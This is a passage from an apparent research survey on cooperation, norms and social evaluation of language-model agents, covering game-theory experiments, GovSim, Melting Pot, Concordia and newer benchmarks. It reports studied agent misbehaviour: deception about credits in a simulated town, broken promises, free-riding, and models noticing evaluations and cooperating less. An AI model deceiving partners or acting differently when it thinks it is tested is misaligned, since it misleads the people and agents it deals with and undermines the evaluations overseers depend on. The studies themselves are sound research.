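Some models also struggle to work out a good strategy from an unfamiliar payoff table. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 random two-player games with neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B's choices came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17%, Llama-3-8B's in 8% and Llama-3-70B's in none. Training can help with some games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on new payoff tables at every step, so they couldn't memorise the answers. The models did well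 on much larger games that could be simplified by crossing out plainly inferior actions, but failed on large games with random extra actions.

### When a new description is a good reason

A story can also carry information that the payoff table leaves out. In the earlier stag hunt, an agent should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. If a story about business suggests a 50% chance that the partner will cooperate and a story about friends suggests 80%, the agent should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. This reasoning could justify the rise in LLaMa-2's stag hunt cooperation from 57% in the business story to 100% in the friends story.

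It can't justify GPT-4's jump in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting there earns more whatever the partner does. Cooperating could be justified if each point a friend earned counted as a fraction w of one of the model's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating would then be worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperating is at least as good if w is 2/3 or more. Against a defector, w need only be 1/4. An agent with a w of 2/3 or more therefore does at least as well by cooperating, whatever the friend does. People respond to descriptions too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which participants cooperated at different rates depending on whether the dilemma had a community-oriented or a market-oriented name.

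Whether the shift is desirable depends on the agent's task. A personal assistant arranging a dinner might rightly treat friends differently from business partners, but a purchasing agent told to maximise its employer's profit should not become generous because a supplier's message sounds friendly.

An experiment has to vary both the situation and the wording to distinguish reasonable inference from sensitivity to wording. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) does this with two hospital managers who each choose whether to transfer emergency supplies to the other, under the standard payoffs. In one version, a shared arrangement covers supplies at both hospitals, and in the other, each hospital has its own. The study combines these versions with five kinds of context, including irrelevant padding, and four wordings of each prompt. A sensible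 agent might respond to the shared arrangement, but it should ignore the padding and the changes in wording.

### Errors in the experiment

Some apparent effects of wording come from the software that runs the game. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their own benchmark and found that a limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. This invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2.

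A separate programming error had reversed their result on framing. After the correction, rewording a bluffing game left Claude Haiku's rate of bluffing near 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%. Such errors also matter in cooperation experiments. The payoff-scale study and Ye and colleagues' simulations both recorded an answer as defection if it was still unreadable after a limited number of retries, so a format that produces more unreadable answers will make the model seem less cooperative. The payoff-scale researchers limited these replacements to 2%, which is too low to account for most of the differences they found.

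### What one cooperation rate predicts

A cooperation rate measured under one prompt is reasonable evidence of how the same version of a model will behave with the same prompt and the same kind of partner. It is weak evidence about a later version. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between providers and between generations of models.

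A model's partner can affect its cooperation as much as the prompt does. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's named dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round with their copies and with one another. When any of them played Llama-3-8B, the pair ended up defecting almost all the time. Two models with the same average cooperation rate can also follow different rules. In the payoff-scale experiment, an agent's own previous move affected its next move more than its partner's previous move did. Qwen3-235B was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

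Opposite effects cancel out in averages over several prompts or models, so a developer learns more from the lowest and highest rates across plausible descriptions, including the units, languages and personas that the agent will meet in use. The newest and largest models need their own tests, because the payoff-scale study used mostly small, cheap versions of commercial models and ran Grok 4.20 without reasoning, while the tests that isolated labels and recall used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Reasoning can change the results greatly and sometimes reduces cooperation. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points.

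Besides being stable across descriptions, an agent's behaviour should change when the incentives do. An agent that always cooperates would pass any test of rewording but do worse than any partner that defects. In the experiment with blue and yellow actions, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed and they could not reciprocate. Most of the language models did not show this drop.

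## Learning, following and enforcing norms

An agent that joins an existing group has to deal with the group's norms as well as its members. It may not know those norms, and they may conflict with the ones it learned elsewhere.

### How a norm helps when no rule fits

Suppose drivers in some country pull over to the right to let ambulances pass. An ambulance comes up behind a line of cars where roadworks have closed the right-hand side. No rule covers this case, but the norm still narrows what the drivers expect of one another, so none of them expects the others to ignore the siren or race the ambulance.

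Even a modest narrowing can be enough for cooperation. In the earlier stag hunt, an agent should cooperate only if its partner is at least 2/3 likely to do so. Suppose the agent would normally give a stranger a 50% chance of cooperating, but knows of a local norm that leads half of those who would otherwise defect to cooperate. The chance rises to 75%, so the agent should cooperate.

A norm also gives agents grounds for complaint. In an earlier example, two agents had learned different patterns of cooperation, so when one defected as its pattern prescribed, the other saw a breach and retaliated from then on. Under a shared norm, both would have known whether the defection was a breach, and if it was, the defector could have recognised the retaliation as a penalty rather than a new attack.

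Agents can also extend a norm to new situations if they know its purpose. Pulling over is meant to clear a path, so the drivers at the roadworks can move left instead. A formal contract that lists the required actions would help here only if whoever wrote it had thought of roadworks. But agents may apply a general principle differently. One driver might move left while another speeds up to get past the roadworks.

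To use norms in this way, an agent must be able to detect a norm, comply with it, sanction those who break it, and revise it when it no longer fits. An agent may have one of these abilities but lack others. For example, a driver who follows a traffic norm even when it leads into roadworks can comply with the norm but fails to revise it.

When serious violations are rare, a newcomer has difficulty telling whether a group enforces its rules, because it seldom sees how the group reacts to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (cited in Hammond and colleagues) found that "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can help groups adapt and cope with uncertainty. Suppose that in 100 interactions, somebody breaks an important rule once and a dress code 20 times. A newcomer that watches them all learns much more about whether the group enforces its rules than it would from the one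 serious violation alone.

Designers can also build such abilities into agents. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) describes a framework called CRSEC, which has separate steps for creating, representing, spreading, evaluating and complying with norms. In a simulated environment, its norms helped reduce conflict between agents.

### Two driving rules on one road

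For the experiment with emergency vehicles described in the first section, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about American and Indian driving rules. Hammond and colleagues reviewed them and used each country's set to fine-tune a copy of GPT-3.5. In each of 40 simulated scenes, an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in text, and each driver model chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A scene counted as a failure if the two choices together blocked the emergency vehicle's path.

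The mismatched pair failed in 31 scenes and the untuned pair in 2, so learning a local rule thoroughly had made the models much worse at working together. The models needed to detect that they were following different rules but had little chance to, because each had to choose without first seeing the other's move. If there is time, agents that want the same outcome can usually solve this problem by having one announce its move and the others follow. Hammond and colleagues say the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

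### Conventions among language models

Agents that interact repeatedly can form a convention without help. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. The whole group settled on one letter with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them.

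A simpler version with two letters shows how this happens. After a success in its first encounter, Llama-3.1-70B repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a failure, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. If the same two agents met again right after a failure, they would usually swap letters and fail again. Random pairing makes this unlikely, so a letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches and spreads. A newcomer with no history would adopt the local letter almost at once, though one that remembers many successes elsewhere might take longer.

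The letters were equally good, but groups settled on some more often than chance would explain. Flint, Aiello and colleagues examined this bias with eleven pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). In groups of 24, Qwen and Phi models tended to settle on "her" and GPT and Llama models on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences, so testing one agent alone would not have predicted which groups would settle on different words.

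Larger groups were more predictable. Flint and colleagues, who simulated large groups using choice probabilities extracted from the models, found that above a certain size, every group of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Two small groups of the same model can therefore form incompatible conventions, but two large ones usually will not. Groups built on different models can form incompatible conventions at any size.

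### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, which always use the other letter, are needed to overturn an established convention. The threshold ranged from 2% of the population for Llama-3-70B, or one agent in 48, to 67% for Llama-2-70B. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. A letter was harder to displace if the model already tended to favour it. Llama-3.1-70B groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

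This matters little for letters, but the same process can keep a group in a position that its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two positions it supported. The agents had no memory and no incentive to agree. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, this formula fitted almost all the results:

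chance of choosing position A = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is A's lead, which runs from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If everyone else supports B, it chooses A only 4% of the time, so a group that starts out supporting B continues to do so, with about 94% in favour. If h is 0.4, an agent surrounded by supporters of B chooses A about 8% of the time. That is enough for support for A to grow, and each agent that switches makes others more likely to follow, until the group has switched to A. This happens when h is above 0.27.

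With Gemma 3 27B, a group can stay stuck with a view that goes against its own leaning on over 60% of the opinion pairs. In one example, 35 agents with fixed opinions joined a group of 50, making up 41% of the combined group. They changed the original group's majority view and then left, and the group kept the new view. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents produced no lasting change. No group in either study changed its position because it had found that the old one no longer worked.

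### Paying to punish

An agent that breaks a naming convention immediately loses points, so nobody has to enforce the convention. In a social dilemma, an agent gains by breaking the norm unless another agent punishes it, and punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off too.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) studies norm enforcement with a diner's dilemma, where four agents split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. If ordering it gains a diner 2 points at the others' expense, and a punishment takes 3 points from the offender and 1 from the punisher, then one punisher is enough to deter the offence. But a diner that orders the cheap meal and leaves punishment to others avoids losing that point each time somebody offends. If agents copy whoever scores best, punishers can disappear and expensive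 orders return.

A metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms, can prevent this. If at least one agent also punishes those who fail to punish, an agent that doesn't punish offenders loses 3 points instead of 1. But once nobody offends, punishers and non-punishers earn the same, so the number of punishers can drift down again unnoticed.

The experiment gave each of eight Llama-3-70B agents a strategy. Some always cooperated and punished offenders, some also enforced the metanorm, and others ordered the expensive meal until they were punished. After each meal, a formula made agents likely to adopt the strategy of a higher-scoring agent. When the researchers let the model set the size of the penalties, the strategy of cooperating only after being punished took over. When they fixed the penalty at three or six times what the punisher lost, the strategies that punished replaced all the others. The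 six runs were short and the prompts told agents whom to punish, so the results show that the model can enforce norms when instructed, but not that it would do so without instructions.

Punishment can protect bad norms as well as good ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a simulation of metanorms in which the prompt made agents very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished. Human groups have also used sanctions to enforce food taboos and sometimes harmful practices. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) therefore sets out a plan to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

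### The donor game

A group can also enforce a norm by withholding help. In the donor game, one agent decides how much to give to another that it may never meet again. Giving benefits the donor only if other agents later reward generosity. If the others give to everyone, an agent that never gives does best, so a stable norm has to exclude such agents from receiving help.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models would develop such a norm over generations. Twelve copies of a model played for twelve rounds, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written. The better-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

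Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and often collapsed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Punishment can therefore help one population enforce a norm but harm another. Groups of the same model also reached different levels of cooperation, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to sensitivity to initial conditions. These models are old. Each group also contained only one model, so the results do not show whether a generous norm survives when agents running other models join.

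### A shared lake and "what if everybody did that?"

The 54% survival rate in the first section comes from GovSim, in which agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. Each month they privately decide how much to take and then discuss the situation. A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the resource collapses. Piatti and colleagues (2024) found in *Cooperate or Collapse* that communication reduced overuse by 21%.

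Another possible remedy is universalization, which means asking "what if everybody did that?" before acting. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100. They can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one agent takes 20, the lake still recovers to 80 tonnes, so the damage looks small, but if all five take 20, no fish are left.

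Piatti and colleagues concluded that universalization helps agents sustain the resource, on the theory that agents otherwise fail to foresee the long-term effects of their choices. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) re-examined this claim and quotes the instruction, which tells agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The simulation calculates that amount for them, so any improvement could come from the calculation as much as from the moral principle. A fairer test would compare this instruction with one that states the limit without mentioning what would happen if everyone exceeded it.

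Agents also have to apply the principle to the right kind of rule. In the earlier game with two green squares, asking "what if everybody did that?" counts against both going up and going down. The agents need to universalize a rule that assigns roles, such as "red goes up and blue goes down".

A good limit can also become outdated. If the fish stock left in the lake increased by only half each month, the five agents could take a total of 33 of the 100 tonnes without shrinking the stock from month to month. If they kept to the old norm of 10 tonnes each, they would leave 50 tonnes, start the second month with 75, leave 25 and start the third with less than 38. The norm would still allow them to take 50, so the stock would collapse even though every agent had complied.

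Newer studies still use GovSim. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B and varies the relationships between agents, but builds each group from copies of one model. The 2025 reproduction did the same when it repeated the original experiments, but it also tested groups of different models. Results from groups of copies are much weaker evidence about how strangers would share a resource.

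### When agents meet other groups' norms

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observed mixed groups for longer. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, the same roles and the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents could vote to change the rules. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table shows the percentage of actions that were assaults, thefts or arson.

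| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call these changes "normative drift" and suggest that agents partly adopt the norms of those around them. Grok's improvement is large enough to take seriously, but it may reflect less retaliation instead. In the all-Grok town, violence spread quickly and every agent was dead within four days, so many attacks may have been retaliation. A Grok agent with calmer neighbours has less to retaliate against, even if it has learned no new norm. Claude's increase consists of three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the offences in the mixed town, so copies of the same model behaved very differently even in the same town. The researchers ran each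 town several times and got broadly similar outcomes, but the figures come from one run of each.

The towns also show that formal compliance can be a poor sign of cooperation. The Claude agents committed none of the counted crimes and added 32 articles to their constitution. Yet their town had the most confirmed deception, including 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it had some. In the GPT-5-mini town, agents proposed rules but none voted on them, and all of the agents died.

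Groups of agents may also have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger et al., 2026) repeated, with AI agents, an experiment in which participants agree on a principle for distributing income before learning their own income class. Both people and AI agents favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off, and the AI groups agreed on this more consistently. But the choice of model and the language of the agents' personas significantly affected their judgements, so agents that differ in either could disagree about what fairness requires.

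### Who supplies the stakes

Anagnou and Salge object that most of these experiments cannot show which norms language models would form by themselves, because the experimenters choose the agents' goals. The naming game rewards agents for matching, and formal models predict that such a reward will produce a convention. Agents in the donor game are told to maximise their final holdings, and the highest scorers then shape the next generation.

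Three tests have been proposed for a norm. Behaviour in the group must become more uniform. The uniformity must depend, or have depended, on agents being able to reward or punish one another. Similar groups must also be able to settle on different behaviour. The naming game passes all three tests in small groups. When groups are large enough that they all pick the same word, it fails the third test, because the models' built-in preferences decide the outcome.

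Anagnou and Salge concede that many experiments with people also specify the payoffs, but researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. The payoffs determine less of the outcome than the objection suggests. They explain why agents in the naming game try to match each other, but not why some models settle on "her" and others on "his". In the donor game, one model cooperated more than another under the same rules and with the same goal.

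Models also conform when nobody rewards them for it, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents did. Anagnou and Salge describe another experiment, in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing peers argue for the other option. Five of six models conformed more when social pressure was higher, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret. The peers could not reward or punish anyone, so the experiment shows a tendency that a group could use to enforce a norm, but it doesn't show a group maintaining one.

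The objection matters most for agents whose instructions contain no score. A purchasing agent might be told to "get a good deal" and to be helpful to the supplier's agent, and its training will influence which of these it puts first. Anagnou and Salge suggest studying this by giving agents either open-ended instructions or explicit payoffs in otherwise identical situations. They also advise measuring what agents do after a sanction, because a language model may apologise, promise to change and then carry on as before.

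## Tests in social situations the agents have not seen

An agent that cooperates well in training may have learned how to handle its training situations rather than how to cooperate in general. A stricter test uses rules and other agents that the agent did not encounter in training. These other agents are called the background population. The tester also varies how much of the group consists of copies of the tested agent, which are the majority in a resident test and the minority in a visitor test.

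### Residents and visitors

Suppose every pair among ten agents plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In the resident test, eight agents follow the tested rule and two always defect. In each visitor test, two agents follow the tested rule and eight belong to the background population. The table gives the tested agents' average points per match.

| Tested rule | Resident, with 2 defectors | Visitor, among 8 tit-for-tat players | Visitor, among 8 unconditional cooperators |
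|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 23.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | 25.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 10 | 13.6 | 45.6 |

The resident test shows whether a cooperative group can withstand uncooperative newcomers. In this test, the tested agents' own scores show little of the difference between the two cooperative rules. The two defectors average 45.6 points among unconditional cooperators but only 13.6 among tit-for-tat players, so defecting would be advantageous in the first group but not in the second.

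A visitor test shows whether a newcomer can fit in with the way a group already behaves, so its result depends heavily on the group. Among unconditional cooperators, the agent that always defects gets the best score in the table. A high score is therefore a sign of cooperation only if cooperating with the background population scores higher than defecting. Tewolde and colleagues note more generally that games like these have no independent measure of performance, so a tester can only measure how well an agent does relative to some population.

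### Melting Pot

This method comes from Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, combined 21 simulated environments with different background populations of co-players to make more than 80 test scenarios. Building a new environment takes about as much work as building a computer game, but reinforcement learning can produce new co-players fairly easily. The tested agents may train in the environment as much as their designers like, but they meet the background population only in the test. The expanded version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), also keeps the environment familiar to isolate the effect of new social situations.

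Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own reward with agents trained on the group's, and neither kind of training was best in every game. In a stag hunt, two of the three learning methods did about equally well in training with either reward. With unfamiliar co-players, the agents trained on the group's reward fell closer to the level of random play, because they had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them. In Clean Up, the original version of the game with apples and a dirty river, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play.

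Melting Pot also includes a universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. This exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work. In a game about running chemical reactions, one method did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in this one, because some of its agents had learned specialised roles.

A 2023 contest showed that entrants can score well without cooperating. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 withheld scenarios, and that eight beat the best existing method. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each of the four environments, including a way to tell its own agents from the background population. High-scoring teams often left the background population with low scores. In one recorded game, two tested agents eliminated the only outsider and then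 shared its territory.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results and found that the top entries outperformed the others mainly in scenarios that did not require cooperative skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that future contests also measure what happens to the background population, a measure that would have revealed the difference between the two groups of defectors in the example above.

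### The Concordia contest

That contest's 2024 successor tested language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based simulator. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the five kinds of scenario and the skills the organisers expected each to require.

| Scenario | What happens | Expected skills |
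|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information and social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
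| Labour action | Workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate a defensive alliance that their own people must support | Negotiation, persuasion |

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by using a better one. The teams wrote only the surrounding program, which managed the agent's memory and decided what to ask the model before each action. A separate "game master" program determined the result of each attempted action.

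During development, the teams could test their agents on public scenarios once a day. The final evaluation used 14 withheld scenarios with new co-players, times, places and numbers of players. The co-players followed patterns such as naive generosity, stubbornness or cooperating only with cooperators. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but a few included uncooperative populations to check whether agents would let themselves be exploited. All 14 belonged to the five kinds that the teams had practised on, so the contest was a stronger test of cooperation with new partners than of cooperation under new rules.

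Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores in each scenario so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.426. Agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did clearly better than the "rational agent" baseline, a simple program that used the same model, and most of the others did about as well as the baseline or worse.

Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios before the contest began, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results. But in their descriptions, convention following appears only in the reality show, coordination only in the pub scenario, and persuasion in everything except haggling, so some other difficulty in those scenarios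 could have caused the drops.

The five best agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first fell to last of the six on the contest's main rating, below the baseline, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. Its program chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The winner, which had ranked fourth in the earlier stage, looked for common ground among the agents while tracking its own expected profit. These results show that a ranking can depend heavily on the co-players, but a single tournament can't establish that the agents' designs caused the change.

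Several entrants reported scoring much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that these agents were fitted too closely to the practice scenarios, though harder final scenarios would also have lowered scores. The model also caused failures. It sometimes produced irrelevant text, and agents often promised one thing and did another. The score of 0.426 is therefore a poor measure of what current models can do.

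### Newer models under hidden rules

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest with newer models, but a similar test from October 2026 withholds more of the rules. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two games with tens of millions of possible sets of rules. Each team of five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps under one hidden set of rules. The agents could not talk to one another, but each could carry written lessons from one trial to the next.

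As in Clean Up, agents in OpenCleanup get no reward for cleaning, but they first have to find out which ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Seven of the 16 possible pairs work. In OpenHarvest, apples differ in value and in how fast they grow back, and a picked apple grows back only while others remain nearby.

Agents learned most of the tool rules they would ever know in the first two trials of OpenCleanup. After that, the work of cleaning fell to fewer of them. Guo and colleagues measure this with the effective number of cleaners,

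1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of the cleaning. Five equal shares give 5. If one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each, the result is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the river clean anyway, but teams of GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Some agents had noted that they could leave the cleaning to others.

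In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest because the agents waited for apples to grow back, but they ran out sooner after the second trial. By then almost every agent had written in its notes that restraint didn't help because rivals took the apples. Those rivals were copies of the same model, so the agents were reacting to behaviour they all shared.

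Eating an apple immediately makes sense for each agent alone. Suppose that leaving one apple on a tree eventually produces three more, and that all five agents are equally quick to pick them. An agent that waits can expect a fifth of the four apples, or 0.8, which is less than the one it could have eaten immediately. If all five agents leave an apple, there are 20 to share and each gets four.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team, so each was a visitor. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 took on a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped waiting for apples to grow back, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it had with the other models'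 single-model teams.

The two games had different results because one agent can clean a river for everybody, but if one agent spares apples, others can take them. A capable agent's cooperation therefore helps a mixed group much more in some situations than in others. The results come from only three sets of rules per game, and the agents might have agreed to take turns if they had been able to talk.

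### Objections to testing with simple dilemmas

Some researchers in cooperative AI doubt that we can learn much from such experiments about agents in real use. The classic dilemmas are very simple and resemble textbook games, so their results are easy to interpret but hard to apply elsewhere. Results from more realistic scenarios are harder to interpret. If a Concordia agent fails to secure an alliance between two villages, it may have been unwilling to compromise, or it may have lost track of the conversation. Models may also have read about the classic games, and their choices can change with the wording alone.

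Another objection is that models may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their goals. For example, a model told to maximise its own points might cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it misread the payoffs. This would be falsely reassuring, because a more capable successor would defect. CoopEval's results are consistent with this objection, since only the oldest model it tested often cooperated in the one-shot games. The same results make the objection weaker for current models, whose choices in such games more often reflect a strategy.

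Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, checked for this in a simulated economy where each agent pays 10 credits per round and shuts down if its balance drops below zero. In one example, an agent with 9 credits can earn 1 credit, which leaves it with exactly zero after the fee and keeps it running, or let another agent earn 100 and shut down itself. The table shows how often the models' reasoning or stated reasons mentioned that the situation might be a test or a simulation.

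| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt stating that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost never | Almost never |

Even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, most responses didn't mention it. A model can evidently have this information without mentioning it, so the figures for the ordinary prompt are minimum estimates. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Perrault and Wilder could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries for the other two.

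It is less clear how much recognising a test changes the agents' behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative under the evaluation prompt, but that prompt also told them that success meant a high average number of credits, and they may have been responding to that goal. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving every agent the goal and telling only half of them that they are in a test.

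### Measuring one property at a time

The researchers who raise these objections propose studying the properties that make agents cooperate, instead of judging an agent by whether it cooperates in a whole scenario. They list 27 properties in five groups:

- what motivates the agent, such as altruism, spite or patience
- how well it understands itself and others
- how it communicates and makes commitments, including whether it keeps promises, threatens or deceives
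- how it recognises, follows and enforces norms
- how well it reasons strategically, including how easily others can exploit it

The proposal requires some experiments to establish how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and others to measure whether a particular agent has that property. Testers can check one property with many different tasks, which reduces the influence of any single wording. Agents may also find it harder to recognise a short task about keeping a promise as a test than a scenario about an invented village under attack. Testers need to distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent that can deceive may rarely do so.

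Perrault and Wilder's experiment shows why a property can be more informative than a cooperation rate. When they told GPT-5.6 Sol that future partners would see its choices, it gave more weight to other agents' earnings, which suggests that it cooperates partly for its reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner whether or not its choices were public. On this evidence, moving to a platform without reputation records should reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's cooperation more than Claude's. However, Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions change easily with the framing of the task, so this prediction may fail in a new setting.

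Tešić and colleagues' reanalysis of the Melting Pot contest shows how measured properties could be combined into a forecast. For each entry, they estimated seven abilities, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, and a base rate of success that applies wherever a scenario doesn't need an ability. The predicted score is the product of the seven numbers. Suppose an agent has a base rate of 0.95, a reciprocity of 0.6 and a convention following of 0.5. The forecasts are then:

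- no ability needed: 0.95⁷ = 0.70
- reciprocity needed: 0.6 × 0.95⁶ = 0.44
- reciprocity and convention following needed: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95⁵ = 0.23

For most entries, these forecasts were better than predicting the entry's average score, but for several they explained little of the variation. The approach's main weakness is that it depends on choosing and defining the right properties. If the list leaves out an important one, the forecast can fail without warning. Teaching and sanctioning were needed in exactly the same scenarios, so their effects could not be separated in the data. Multiplying the abilities assumes that strength in one never makes up for weakness in another, although a persuasive agent might need less skill at punishing.

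The proposal's supporters therefore still think whole scenarios are useful for checking predictions made from the properties. They also concede that the tendencies of current models come largely from training to be helpful and harmless, and may be of little use for predicting the behavior of future agents trained for other purposes.

### From the test to real use

Moving an agent from a test into use is itself a distribution shift, partly because the agent's share of the population changes. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. That share can change overnight if a competitor recalls its cars.

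In the earlier example with ten agents, eight unconditional cooperators with two defectors average 23.3 points per match, well above the 10 they would get by always defecting. With only three cooperators and seven defectors, a case that a resident test alone would miss, the cooperators average 6.7 and would do better by defecting.

The co-players can also be new to an agent. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players make non-binding deals in private while racing to reach secret goals. People were significantly less reliable partners than language models and accepted deals without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the models. An agent tested only with other models would be used to partners that are more reliable and less likely to bargain than people.

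A background population usually stays fixed during a test, but after an agent is released, competitors can study it and train their own agents to exploit it, much as the small model in the coin-splitting game learned to lie about the rules. A good result against the co-players in the test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will hold up against these new ones.

Test scores also become less reliable when developers use them to choose an agent. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that version was probably lucky and will do worse in use. The Concordia teams watched a public leaderboard and adjusted their agents to it, which may help explain why some scored lower on the withheld scenarios.

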